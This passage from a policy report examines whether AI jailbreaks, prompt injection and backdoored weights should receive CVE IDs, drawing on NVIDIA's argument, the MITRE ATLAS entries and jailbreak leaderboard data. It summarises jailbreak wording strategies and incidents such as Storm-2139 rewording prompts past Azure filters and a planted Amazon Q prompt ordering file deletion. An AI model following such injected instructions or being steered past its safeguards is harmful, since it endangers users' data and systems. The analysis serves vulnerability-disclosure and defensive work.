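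This sorting creates a problem even if the company handles every report well, because a report to a private safety channel doesn't produce a shared identifier. Suppose a jailbreak works on an OpenAI model both in ChatGPT and in Microsoft's cloud, where customers can use some of the same models. One researcher reports it to OpenAI and another reports it to Microsoft. Both companies may respond, but a customer or a third researcher would have no public number linking the two reports to the same flaw.

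### Third parties with AI in their scope

Some CNAs are security companies that look for flaws in other people's AI products. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, joined the CVE program in December 2023. According to HiddenLayer (2023), it can assign IDs for flaws in its own products and for new flaws in third-party software that no other CNA covers. Tom Bonner, its vice president of research, described the risks of insecure libraries, applications and services, which are the software around models. The scope doesn't make clear whether model weights also count as software.

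Wiz, a cloud security company, has a similar scope. It can also assign IDs for flaws that others report to it, according to the CVE Program's *Wiz Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2024). A researcher who finds a flaw in a small company's chatbot could therefore report it to Wiz instead of waiting in MITRE's queue.

Neither company can make the first decision about a product in another CNA's scope, and the pilot for AI companies as researcher CNAs has much the same limit. So each AI developer that joins the program makes it harder for third parties to assign CVE IDs to its products. If more developers join, as CISA wants, the CVE Records for AI software will probably improve, because developers know which versions are affected. But more developers will also be the first to decide whether flaws in their own models count as vulnerabilities.

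Being a CNA doesn't guarantee that a company will assign CVE IDs. In December 2024, the CVE Program reported that its Secretariat had contacted 124 CNAs that had been inactive for a year, out of just over 400 CNAs in total. Some had misunderstood their responsibilities or relied on outside services such as bug bounty programs. Others claimed they had no vulnerabilities to disclose.

### When the developer says no

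How a researcher can get around a refusal depends on why the developer refused. If OpenAI confirms a leak in ChatGPT but declines to assign an ID because the flaw is server-side, the researcher can go straight to a CNA of last resort, because the company agrees that there is a vulnerability. MITRE does not publish a Record until somebody discloses the vulnerability. OpenAI asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, so a researcher who cooperates will normally get the Record only after that.

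Getting a CVE ID for a jailbreak is harder, because OpenAI doesn't accept that a jailbreak is a vulnerability in CVE's sense. If the jailbreak is already public, the researcher can go to a Root without the usual wait of up to 72 hours, because OpenAI has documented in advance that it won't assign an ID. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, which can be more than 72 hours if they span a weekend.

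If the case reaches MITRE's CNA of last resort, the researcher has to identify what is affected, categorize the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and unique. Uniqueness could be hard to establish, because a new wording of an old role-play trick may be the same flaw, and without earlier Records there is little to compare it with.

CNAs also have a newer, experimental process called "Dibs", which they use to coordinate on GitHub when a high-profile public flaw has no ID. The CVE Board heard that this is needed when several CNAs each say another is responsible. Dibs could help with an attack on a model that one company trained and another put into its product. It would not help if everyone agreed that the developer was responsible and the developer had refused to assign an ID.

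It is hard to tell whether anyone has taken a jailbreak through a dispute. Participants in one CVE Board meeting complained that current limitations slow disputes down and make it hard to track the status and history of individual cases. If even insiders have this trouble, outsiders can hardly count the disputes about jailbreaks. Millie is not a known example, because nothing in its Record suggests that 1millionbot refused an ID and was overruled.

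### Reasons and incentives

OpenAI doesn't explain in its policy why it excludes jailbreaks, but there are sensible reasons to handle them separately. The people who fix code may not be able to retrain a model or adjust its filters. A CVE ID mainly helps many organizations coordinate, so it is less useful for ChatGPT, which only OpenAI can change. A public CVE Record could also draw attention to a jailbreak that still works. NVIDIA has gone further and argued that CVE IDs should be assigned to flaws in applications and frameworks, not in models.

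It also generally makes sense to ask the supplier first. For example, only OpenAI can inspect its servers to see how far an attacker could have gone. Outside CNAs have less information, which may be why INCIBE's Record for Millie lists the same version as both affected and fixed.

A company that assigns CVE IDs for its own products has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether to publish a lasting record of their failures. Radical Notion's page, for example, uses Anthropic's 39 CVEs to describe the company's "vulnerability posture". A competitor with as many flaws but a higher threshold for assigning IDs would look safer on such a page, which gives companies an incentive to stay quiet. MITRE says some researchers may prefer to ask it for an ID because it is neutral and has no commercial interests.

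Roots are supposed to provide a check by resolving disputes within their scopes, but a Root can also be an AI developer. The CVE Program lists Google as one. If a dispute over one of Google's models went to Google's Root, the company would be reviewing its own refusal, and the researcher would have to appeal to the Top-Level Root for an independent decision.

Ordinary software companies have the same conflict of interest, and many disclose flaws anyway. Microsoft and Google, for example, chose to publish cloud flaws they could have fixed quietly. The conflict probably matters more for jailbreaks, because a company can admit that a jailbreak works and still call it a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, which leaves outsiders with no factual claim to check.

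## Should a flaw in the model itself get a CVE ID?

AI developers that keep jailbreaks out of CVE rarely explain why, but NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also releases AI models and software, has published a detailed argument for excluding them. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* (September 2025), the company proposes giving CVE IDs to the software that loads and uses a model, and almost never to the model itself.

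### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA describes model weights as static files that do nothing until a framework loads them. In its view, most proposals to give a model a CVE ID fall into three categories. Some describe flaws in an application or framework, such as insecure handling of user sessions. Others describe supply chain problems, such as tampered weights or a poisoned dataset, which NVIDIA would mostly handle by checking where files come from. The third category covers statistical behaviors that come with machine learning, such as memorizing training data, bias and susceptibility to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA does not count these behaviors as vulnerabilities and wants application developers to guard against them.

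NVIDIA asks two questions in each case. Has the model failed at its intended function of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property? And is the issue unique to this model, so that a CVE ID would help users identify and fix it? If every model has the issue, NVIDIA thinks an ID would only record that a known kind of attack exists. NVIDIA expects both answers to be no in almost all cases.

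NVIDIA then considers the main types of attack. An attacker can copy a model by sending it a very large number of queries, but only if the service allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail. An attacker can also extract parts of the training data, which NVIDIA would prevent by monitoring queries or adding privacy protections to the system. If a model file runs malicious code when opened, NVIDIA places the fault in the file format or the framework. It says that in a jailbreak, the model applies its parameters "as trained", and the application has failed to detect or limit hostile queries.

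According to a summary of the talk, O'Lincoln (2025) took a similar position in *Models and Systems* at VulnCon, arguing that most exploitable AI vulnerabilities are in the system around the model. The CVE list fits that description, but flaws in the model itself may still deserve IDs.

NVIDIA's way of applying its questions to jailbreaks has two problems. First, NVIDIA says that under CVE policy a vulnerability must violate a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Like OpenAI's policy, this omits the half of CVE's definition about violating a security policy. Second, applying its parameters as trained doesn't show that a model worked as intended. curl also ran its code exactly as written when it picked the wrong user's password. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests intends it to refuse them, so a jailbroken model has failed to do part of what its developer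 intended.

NVIDIA's argument also rules out fewer CVE IDs than its title suggests. If a jailbreak succeeds because the application didn't detect it, the application could be the flawed product, and NVIDIA accepts that any appropriate CVE ID would be assigned to it. A hosted chatbot is an application, so the location of the flaw would not be a reason for its supplier to refuse an ID, though the supplier could still cite the CVE rule on imperfect detection techniques.

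AI companies' policies differ on which attacks they accept reports of. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found seven vendors that excluded some AI attacks because they resulted from expected model behavior. But more than 80% of the policies that mentioned data poisoning, model copying or attacks that reveal training data accepted reports of them. Many companies evidently want to hear about attacks that NVIDIA considers normal inference, although accepting a private report is a smaller commitment than publishing a CVE Record.

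### The comparison with SQL injection

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can add commands to it. In a blind attack, the website doesn't display the stolen data, but the attacker can work it out one bit at a time from how the site responds. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA would view a model that answers a hostile prompt the same way it views the database.

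In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects this kind of comparison. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which ensure that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command. They have no equivalent fix for prompt injection because a language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, and predicts the next token from all of the text. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an attacker may always be able to trick into misusing its privileges.

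This weakens NVIDIA's comparison more than its conclusion. David C's main advice is to use ordinary code to limit what the model can do. For example, while a model reads a stranger's email, it should have no more access than the stranger does. The application's developers would have to make that change, so the application is often still the sensible product to name in a CVE Record.

The comparison to a database works less well for jailbreaks, because an ordinary database isn't trained to refuse harmful questions. If one were, and a user could get an answer by rewording the question, most people would look for the flaw in the database.

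### Poisoned weights

NVIDIA makes an exception for models deliberately poisoned during training. Such a model may have a backdoor that anyone who knows the trigger can reproduce, and the affected weights are a specific file that people can track. NVIDIA accepts that this may warrant a CVE ID, although it thinks checking where data and files came from is often a better remedy.

NVIDIA's position here is close to that of companies that want CVE to cover more of AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (January 2026) argues that CVE has focused on vulnerabilities and left out malicious components such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. The company wants new standards for AI flaws built into CVE because security teams already use the system and would adopt the standards faster. It points out that the White House's AI Action Plan also favors existing channels for sharing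 information about AI vulnerabilities.

Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it would probably benefit from a larger catalog of threats to detect. It doesn't explain in its proposal how a CNA would decide which flaws qualify or what a Record for a poisoned dataset would contain. For a tampered model, CVE may need less change than the company suggests, because the rules already allow a CNA to assign an ID to a maliciously modified product.

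Some evidence suggests that file checks and advisories are not enough without better habits. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined how developers use vulnerable models in their code. Many developers did not check the file's hash, a short fingerprint that would show whether the file was the one they expected, even though security advisories were available. Some explicitly turned off the framework's safeguards. A CVE ID would give scanners something to search for, but developers would still have to run the scanners and act on the results.

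### Is a jailbreak a property of all models?

NVIDIA's question about uniqueness is based on a common objection, that jailbreaks are a property of all models rather than a defect in one. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues considered a similar objection in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), long before jailbreaks were widely known, when they asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE IDs. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) helps researchers and suppliers handle vulnerabilities and is a CNA.

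Spring and colleagues' main example was a flaw that affects an enormous number of models. CERT/CC had published a note warning that attackers can make classifiers give wrong answers if the classifiers were trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network's weights in small steps. The researchers went through the 2020 CVE rules and concluded that the flaw seemed to deserve a single ID.

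They pointed to precedents in cryptography. CVE-2004-2761 covers MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, because researchers can create different files with the same fingerprint. CVE-2014-3566 covers a protocol for encrypting web traffic. Both flaws affected more than one product. The 2020 rules, like today's, called for one shared ID when nobody could use a protocol or other specification securely. So a flaw that affected everything of a certain kind could still get an ID, but the affected products would share it rather than each getting their own.

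Several of the CERT/CC analysts, including some of the paper's authors, nevertheless preferred to treat the gradient descent flaw as a weakness, which belongs in CWE. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier is responsible for fixing it. Some models never receive input from an attacker. The only known remedy was to add layers of defense around the model. The paper left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

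The analysts have a good point about the general flaw, because a CVE Record stating that people can jailbreak language models would apply almost everywhere and nobody could ever close it. But that doesn't rule out an ID for a particular jailbreak of a particular model. As Spring and colleagues note, when two web browsers each have a buffer overflow, a common kind of memory error, the flaws get separate CVE IDs.

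Models also differ greatly in how easy they are to jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four leading models, run in July 2026 for the safety organization FAR.AI. The tests used 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. For Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the experts' were universal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

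That doesn't make Fable 5 or Sol immune. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also worked on the leaderboard. Every model probably has some jailbreak, but they clearly don't all have the same ones. Many jailbreaks would therefore pass at least part of NVIDIA's uniqueness test, since users could learn from an ID which models are affected.

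The objection is no stronger for open-weight models or for agents. If anything, open weights make it easier for outsiders to check whether an attack on one model also works on another. Two agents built on different models may also react differently to the same attack.

### Can a flaw without a complete fix have an ID?

Another objection is that jailbreaks have no discrete fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google thinks disclosure programs are unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. They disagree, saying that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

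Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case that supports both sides. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Using this method, they got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects harmful requests. Within about two weeks, the classifier could block the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

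So the supplier could respond to a specific jailbreak with a quick, targeted repair. But the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic still considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust. The repair was also made in the service around the model, so NVIDIA could reasonably argue that an ID for this jailbreak should name the service.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of NIST argues mathematically that no set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. In his version, any system for checking prompts cannot verify at least one true statement about them.

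Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary from July 2026, cites this work as mathematical proof that jailbreaks can never be eliminated. That seems too strong. In Vassilev's proof, the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop all jailbreaks, although it would also make the model useless. A better, practical reason to expect more jailbreaks is that people can express the same request in so many ways.

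Suppliers can stop some jailbreaks even if they cannot prevent all of them. Vassilev also expects that updating guardrails against newly discovered prompts will make attacks harder. Similarly, every large piece of ordinary software has bugs, but its developers still fix individual bugs and assign them CVE IDs.

CVE also accepts flaws that no patch can repair. Making MD5 secure would turn it into a different algorithm, so users have to switch to another one. Retraining as a fix also has a precedent. CVE-2019-8760 covers a flaw in Face ID, Apple's facial recognition system, which Apple fixed by improving its machine learning models, according to Spring and colleagues. Apple gave no details, and Face ID is an easier case to accept because its purpose is to keep strangers out of a device.

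The objection is stronger for open weights. A supplier can add a filter to its own service, but not to copies of the model on other people's computers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that disclosing attacks is especially risky for open-weight models because nobody can patch them centrally. Nobody can patch curl centrally either, but its users can install a new version that behaves almost exactly like the old one. A retrained model may behave differently in many ways, so a company that built a product on the old weights may have to retest everything.

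The objection is weaker for agents. A developer may be unable to make the model refuse every instruction to delete files, but can often remove the agent's permission to delete them.

Many organizations have policies that require them to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, as Spring and colleagues point out, so CVE Records of flaws they can't fix would cause problems. Some CERT/CC analysts hesitated over the gradient descent flaw partly for that reason. A company that uses a language model could be permanently in breach of its own policy unless the policy allowed it to reduce the risk in other ways or accept it.

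CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has argued for that kind of change. It wants the security community to develop more defenses other than patches, partly because people might then disclose flaws they otherwise wouldn't. If suppliers can't secure their machine learning products, users and their security teams have to make more of the decisions, and they need information to do so.

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, takes a similar view. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI, many of which are only partially patchable and can persist from one model version to the next. It recommends managing some of them as structural risks instead of patchable bugs. However, it doesn't treat the lack of a complete fix as a reason to leave a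 flaw out, and it calls for clear criteria for fitting AI flaws into existing vulnerability management.

### Attacks that work only sometimes

A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the same jailbreak may succeed on one try and fail on the next. In *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller gives this as one reason AI failures don't fit the usual idea of a vulnerability with clear, reproducible steps.

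But exploits for many accepted vulnerabilities also work only some of the time. CVE-2024-6387 is a timing bug in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. The researchers who found it needed about 10,000 tries on average to exploit it. It still counts as a vulnerability because an attacker can automate the tries. A jailbreak that works once in 25 tries is much more reliable than that exploit.

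The OpenSSH researchers, however, could point to the code that caused the bug and explain why attempts to exploit it usually failed. For a jailbreak, the only evidence may be a success rate. A CNA would need to know how many times the researcher tried, which model version and settings they used, and who decided whether each answer counted as a success.

Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could be a security policy. If a supplier promises that its classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time, and an attacker can choose inputs that make it wrong half the time, the attacker has violated the policy. They admit that security analysts may find policies based on probability hard to reason about.

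According to *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, organizers of an AI testing event at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference had difficulty identifying which AI problems people should report. They therefore stated the model's intended behavior in its model card, a document that describes a model for its users, so that testers could compare their results with it. This is sensible, but it works only if the supplier is specific about what the model should do.

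A low attack success rate offers less protection when a model's weights are open, because attackers can retry unnoticed on their own computers. A hosted service can watch for repeated attempts and block the account. Agents may be at greater risk because a single successful attack can do lasting damage. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which wrapping models in coding agents made jailbreaks succeed 1.6 times as often on average. A success rate measured on a model alone may therefore understate the rate for an agent built on it.

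### Models that change without a version number

A curl user can check which version they have, but a ChatGPT or Claude user may see the same product name for months while the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its filters. Anthropic kept the name Fable 5 after adding the new classifier, so a Record that listed "Fable 5" as affected would have been out of date almost immediately.

The lack of a version number is mainly a record-keeping problem. CVE allows suppliers to identify affected products by date, and Microsoft and Google already assign IDs to flaws in cloud services that they update continuously. A rule that excluded flaws for lacking a version number would exclude many of those too. OpenAI generally refuses IDs for flaws on its servers, but that policy covers ordinary server bugs as well as flaws in models.

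A date doesn't always identify which model someone used, because a supplier may send some users to a new version before others. Outsiders usually can't find out which version they had. Only the supplier can reliably fill in the dates, which gives it yet more influence over the Record.

The objection doesn't apply to open weights. A downloaded file stays the same until somebody changes it, and its hash identifies it more precisely than most version numbers do. Spring and colleagues noted in 2020 that some published models had been available for years. Retrained copies are harder to track because each has a different hash and might not have the flaw.

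A company might install version 3.2 of an AI agent on its own computers while the agent sends requests to a hosted model that changes every few weeks. A useful CVE Record would need to include both the agent's version and the dates when the model was vulnerable.

### Content policy or security policy?

The hardest objection to answer is that refusals enforce a content policy, not a security policy. A user who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, for example, hasn't accessed anyone else's data.

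The earlier objections would all exclude some flaws that CVE readily accepts. This objection would still allow weak cryptography and broken protocols, because cryptography and protocols are meant to protect the confidentiality or integrity of data. It would exclude the jailbreak of the Millie chatbot, at least if the only harm was that the chatbot gave prohibited answers, but that case is unusual.

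According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the vulnerability disclosure programs of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content. The programs focus on issues such as stolen company data and access to other users' accounts.

Keller reports that the CVE Program's AI working group reached a similar early conclusion about prompt injection. An attack can get a CVE ID if it leads to a familiar security problem, such as the exposure of personal data, but generally should not get one if it only bypasses a detection mechanism. By that standard, a jailbreak that produces only forbidden text would usually not qualify.

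The best reply is that attackers are trying to defeat a control that the supplier built to stop them. Vassilev defines the security of an AI system as its ability to withstand attacks that force it to act against its operator's policy, whatever the policy covers. Under that definition, a jailbreak is a security failure. But the definition may be too broad for CVE. If a company trained its chatbot never to discuss competitors, a customer who got it to recommend one would have breached its security.

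Another possible test is what harm the policy is meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. The US government considered the Fable 5 jailbreak serious enough to restrict exports of the model. These are security concerns in the everyday sense, but CVE is about the security of products. A recipe for a poison harms people without compromising the product that supplies it, just as printing the recipe in a book wouldn't give the book a vulnerability.

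*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes giving CVE IDs to AI security flaws and a separate "hazard" identifier to safety problems. Developers would assign the hazard identifiers until there is a central body to manage them. The paper says this could lead to overlapping IDs and confusion, but would still be better than having no identifiers. Using separate systems would avoid stretching CVE's definition, although somebody would still have to decide where borderline cases belong.

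Open weights make the objection stronger, because people who run a model on their own computers can retrain it to remove the refusals altogether.

The distinction often doesn't hold for agents. If a mail assistant relies on its training to keep it from forwarding private files to strangers, that training serves as an access control. Resilient Cyber makes a similar point by comparing a jailbroken customer service chatbot with a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems. The technique may be identical, but jailbreaking the agent can clearly compromise those systems. NVIDIA would reply that nobody should rely on a model's training to control access. That is good advice, but a product built that way has a vulnerability, and a CNA could assign the ID to the agent.

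For plain chatbots, the objection probably justifies, but does not require, refusing an ID under CVE's current definition. Whether CVE should change the definition depends on how useful the IDs would be.

### What an ID would be useful for

The simplest benefit of a CVE ID is that everyone can use it to refer to the same flaw. Keller says findings about AI flaws are scattered across blogs, code repositories and individual advisories, and that the same issue goes by different names. Keller's company sells vulnerability management, but *FLARE-AI* (2026) also finds that efforts to catalog AI vulnerabilities are fragmented. If three researchers report the same jailbreak under three names, a supplier may investigate it three times, and a customer may think there are three problems.

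An ID would help with duplicates only if people agreed on what makes two jailbreaks the same. Timm and colleagues estimated that 67 basic techniques could be combined into more than 100 million distinct jailbreaks, so giving each wording its own ID would be unworkable. The 385 universal jailbreaks in the experts' set for Grok 4.5 probably don't represent 385 separate flaws either, since the experts relied on a small set of effective techniques. An ID would have to cover the underlying technique and how it affects a particular model, with a few examples as evidence.

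If CNAs grouped jailbreaks this way, the number of IDs might be manageable. In 2020, Spring and colleagues expected trained models to need at most several hundred IDs a year. That estimate is certainly out of date, because far more people now build and attack models, but CVE also publishes several times as many Records as it did then.

Another benefit is regression testing, or checking that an update hasn't brought back an old flaw or created a new one. According to Timm and colleagues, the experts' set contained ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 in biology and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, however, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A customer who heard only that the biology problem was gone could easily conclude that the update was safer overall. With a list of identified jailbreaks, the customer could ask the supplier about each one.

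Some suppliers presumably keep such lists privately, but a public ID would let outsiders compare suppliers and see how long each takes to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. They don't propose that CVE do this, but any such organization would need a consistent way to identify and count jailbreaks.

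Companies that build on someone else's model may benefit most from CVE IDs for model flaws. A bank that uses a model for customer service may never hear about a jailbreak that a researcher reported privately to the developer. If the bank received a notice with an ID, it could add a filter, restrict what the model can access or switch to another version. It could do some of this before the developer had a fix.

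According to a summary of their VulnCon 2025 talk, *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*, RAND researchers Kian and Ferguson (2025) compared AI flaws with the categories of CVE, CWE and CVSS and considered whether those frameworks could adapt or whether AI needed new ones. The talk appears to have surveyed existing work without presenting new data, so it is better evidence of interest in the question than of any answer.

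Public IDs for jailbreaks could also do harm by helping attackers find techniques that still work, especially on models with open weights, which nobody can recall. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends deciding how much to publish according to the risk. It suggests that public reports include the system's version, the broad type of attack and examples with the dangerous details removed. That is nearly enough for a CVE Record, which doesn't have to explain how to carry out an attack.

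Spring and colleagues raise a different concern, that researchers who share models for free may see a CVE ID as a mark against their work and stop sharing. This may be especially likely if the Record doesn't show what to change. The concern could matter for small research groups, but companies that sell access to models have less reason to expect to be spared a CVE ID.

### From 30 in 100 to 4 in 100

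Suppose a researcher tries a jailbreak 100 times on one version of a model, and it works 30 times. The developer releases a new version, and the same jailbreak works 4 times in 100.

The improvement is almost certainly real. Allowing for chance, the true success rate is probably between 22% and 40% on the old version and between 2% and 10% on the new one. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each try is independent, it takes two tries on the old version to have about an even chance of at least one success, compared with 17 on the new one. A 90% chance takes 7 tries on the old version and 57 on the new one. Making 57 tries could be a serious obstacle on a hosted service that suspends suspicious accounts, but it may take only a few minutes on someone's own computer.

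The meaning of the result also depends on whether the researcher used the same harmful request in all 100 tries. If so, the new version gives in to that request about 4% of the time. If each try used a different request, the four that succeeded might work every time, and the developer would have fixed the problem for most requests but not for those four. Repeating each request several times would show whether this is the case.

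CVE's glossary counts a change that mitigates a vulnerability as a "fix", so in that sense the developer has released a fix for the jailbreak. But a Record that listed the new version as unaffected would be misleading. It would be more accurate to list both versions as affected and explain that the attack is less likely to work on the new one. Even 0 successes in 100 attempts wouldn't prove that the jailbreak was gone, because the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. A supplier and a CNA would have to agree on a rate low enough to count as fixed, and the right rate would depend on what the model can do.

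If the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, it should get one ID, because the researcher used the same technique on two versions of the same product and nothing suggests that the remaining successes have a separate cause. The lower success rate is new information about the same flaw.

A second ID would make sense if the remaining successes had a cause that the developer could fix independently. There is a precedent in ordinary software. In 2021 the first fix for a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, was incomplete in certain configurations, and the remaining problem got its own ID. Similarly, the four successes might all involve a language that the developer's new filter doesn't check. That gap would be a specific mistake in the filter that the developer could repair without changing anything else.

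Another developer's model with the same problem would need its own ID. If the affected model runs a mail assistant, a 4% success rate may be far too high, since an attacker who emailed 1,000 customers once each could expect about 40 leaks. In that case the assistant should have the ID, and its supplier should remove the assistant's ability to send private files to strangers before trying to lower the rate further.

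## What do MITRE ATLAS, OWASP's lists and CWE catalogue?

A jailbreak that never gets a CVE ID may still fit an entry in another public catalogue. MITRE ATLAS describes what attackers do to AI systems. OWASP, a nonprofit community that publishes security guidance, ranks the main risks of building on AI. CWE, which supplies the weakness labels in CVE Records, describes the mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities. Each entry covers a kind of attack, risk or error, so the people who write it don't have to decide whether a particular jailbreak is a vulnerability in a particular product. They can cover flaws in models much more easily than a CNA can, but defenders learn less from these entries about any one product.

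### The ATLAS matrix

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. According to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks. The core of ATLAS is a matrix whose columns are tactics, meaning an attacker's goals, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Each column lists techniques for achieving that goal, some of which have sub-techniques.

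The ATLAS data file that MITRE (2026) released in July has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers anything from using a product that contains a model to having full knowledge of the model's internals. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a copy of the target model to practice on. ATLAS therefore mostly describes an ordinary break-in, with a model as one of the things the attacker can use or damage.

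MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Prompt injection and jailbreaks are both "Realized". Indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through a web page or document, is only "Demonstrated". The ratings help defenders set priorities, since researchers have shown many attacks on AI that criminals may never use.

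ATLAS has grown quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. By August 2026 it had 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to Expel, and judging by the July file, the number of case studies had roughly doubled. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) attributes more than 45 of the new techniques and sub-techniques to a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Many of the additions concern AI agents, and MITRE now updates the catalogue every month. The growth reflects how much work people are putting into describing attacks and doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

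### The jailbreak entry

A catalogue can cover a model flaw without settling the arguments over CVE, as the ATLAS entry for jailbreaks, AML.T0054, shows. MITRE defines a jailbreak as getting a language model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviors or guardrails and produce output it is supposed to withhold.

This is broader than the usual meaning because it includes changing the weights. Someone can retrain a copy of an open-weight model to stop refusing, or remove part of it, and then share the "uncensored" result on a public site. A CNA would struggle with that case because the person has only altered their own copy, while MITRE only has to describe the method.

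The entry lists nine common ways to word a jailbreak. An attacker might ask the model to play a role, put the request inside a story, translate it, or start with harmless questions and escalate gradually. Programs can also generate jailbreaks, either by copying these strategies or by searching for strings of nonsense that work.

MITRE gives two main reasons an attacker might want to jailbreak a model. One is to obtain forbidden text or hidden information, which it files under the tactic "Defense Evasion". The other is to make an agent use its tools for the attacker, which it files under "Privilege Escalation". The second is clearly a security problem, but the first includes cases that are less clearly so, such as a chatbot explaining how to make a poison. MITRE can put both in one ATLAS entry because nobody has to assign a vulnerability ID or accept responsibility for a fix.

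AML.T0054 doesn't identify which models are vulnerable, so a company can't use it to find out whether role play still works on the model it uses. MITRE notes that developers keep updating their guardrails as new prompts appear.

### Case studies and mitigations

The case studies are the part of ATLAS most like CVE, because each describes something that happened to a particular target. MITRE breaks the attack into steps and attaches a technique to each. It labels a case an "incident" if real attackers carried out the attack and an "exercise" if researchers did. Of the 35 case studies numbered after the September 2025 release, 27 are exercises.

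One of the incidents involved a jailbreak. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to get into Azure OpenAI Service, then sold access through a tool that bypassed the content filters. When the filters blocked a prompt, the group reworded it, for example by describing a celebrity instead of naming them. Its customers made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities, and Microsoft took legal action. The stolen credentials clearly make this a security incident, but a CNA judging only the rewording would face the familiar question of whether the filter was merely imperfect.

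Only four of the 35 summaries mention a CVE ID, and all four IDs are for products built around a model. In one case, somebody inserted a malicious prompt into a coding extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed it in version 1.84.0, but a mistake in the attacker's code kept it from running. Amazon withdrew that version and released 1.85.0, and the flaw received the ID CVE-2025-8217. Amazon could remove the prompt like any other malicious code.

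Some of the other 31 cases involve no flaw in an AI product, such as malware that uses a language model to write its commands. Others describe flaws that suppliers didn't accept as vulnerabilities. Researchers at the security company Lumia showed that an attacker with access to a computer's memory could steal login tokens from the desktop apps for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft replied that the attack did not bypass the kind of security boundary it requires for a CVE ID. MITRE recorded the attack and the companies' answers anyway, so ATLAS includes some disagreements that would not appear in the CVE list.

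ATLAS also lists mitigations, which MITRE describes in a 2024 fact sheet as security concepts and classes of technology that can keep an attack from succeeding. In a copy of the ATLAS data published by PromptRiskDB, one mitigation for prompt injection is to log what the AI system does. That is sensible general advice, but an administrator can't use it to work out which update to install.

### OWASP's ten risks for language model applications

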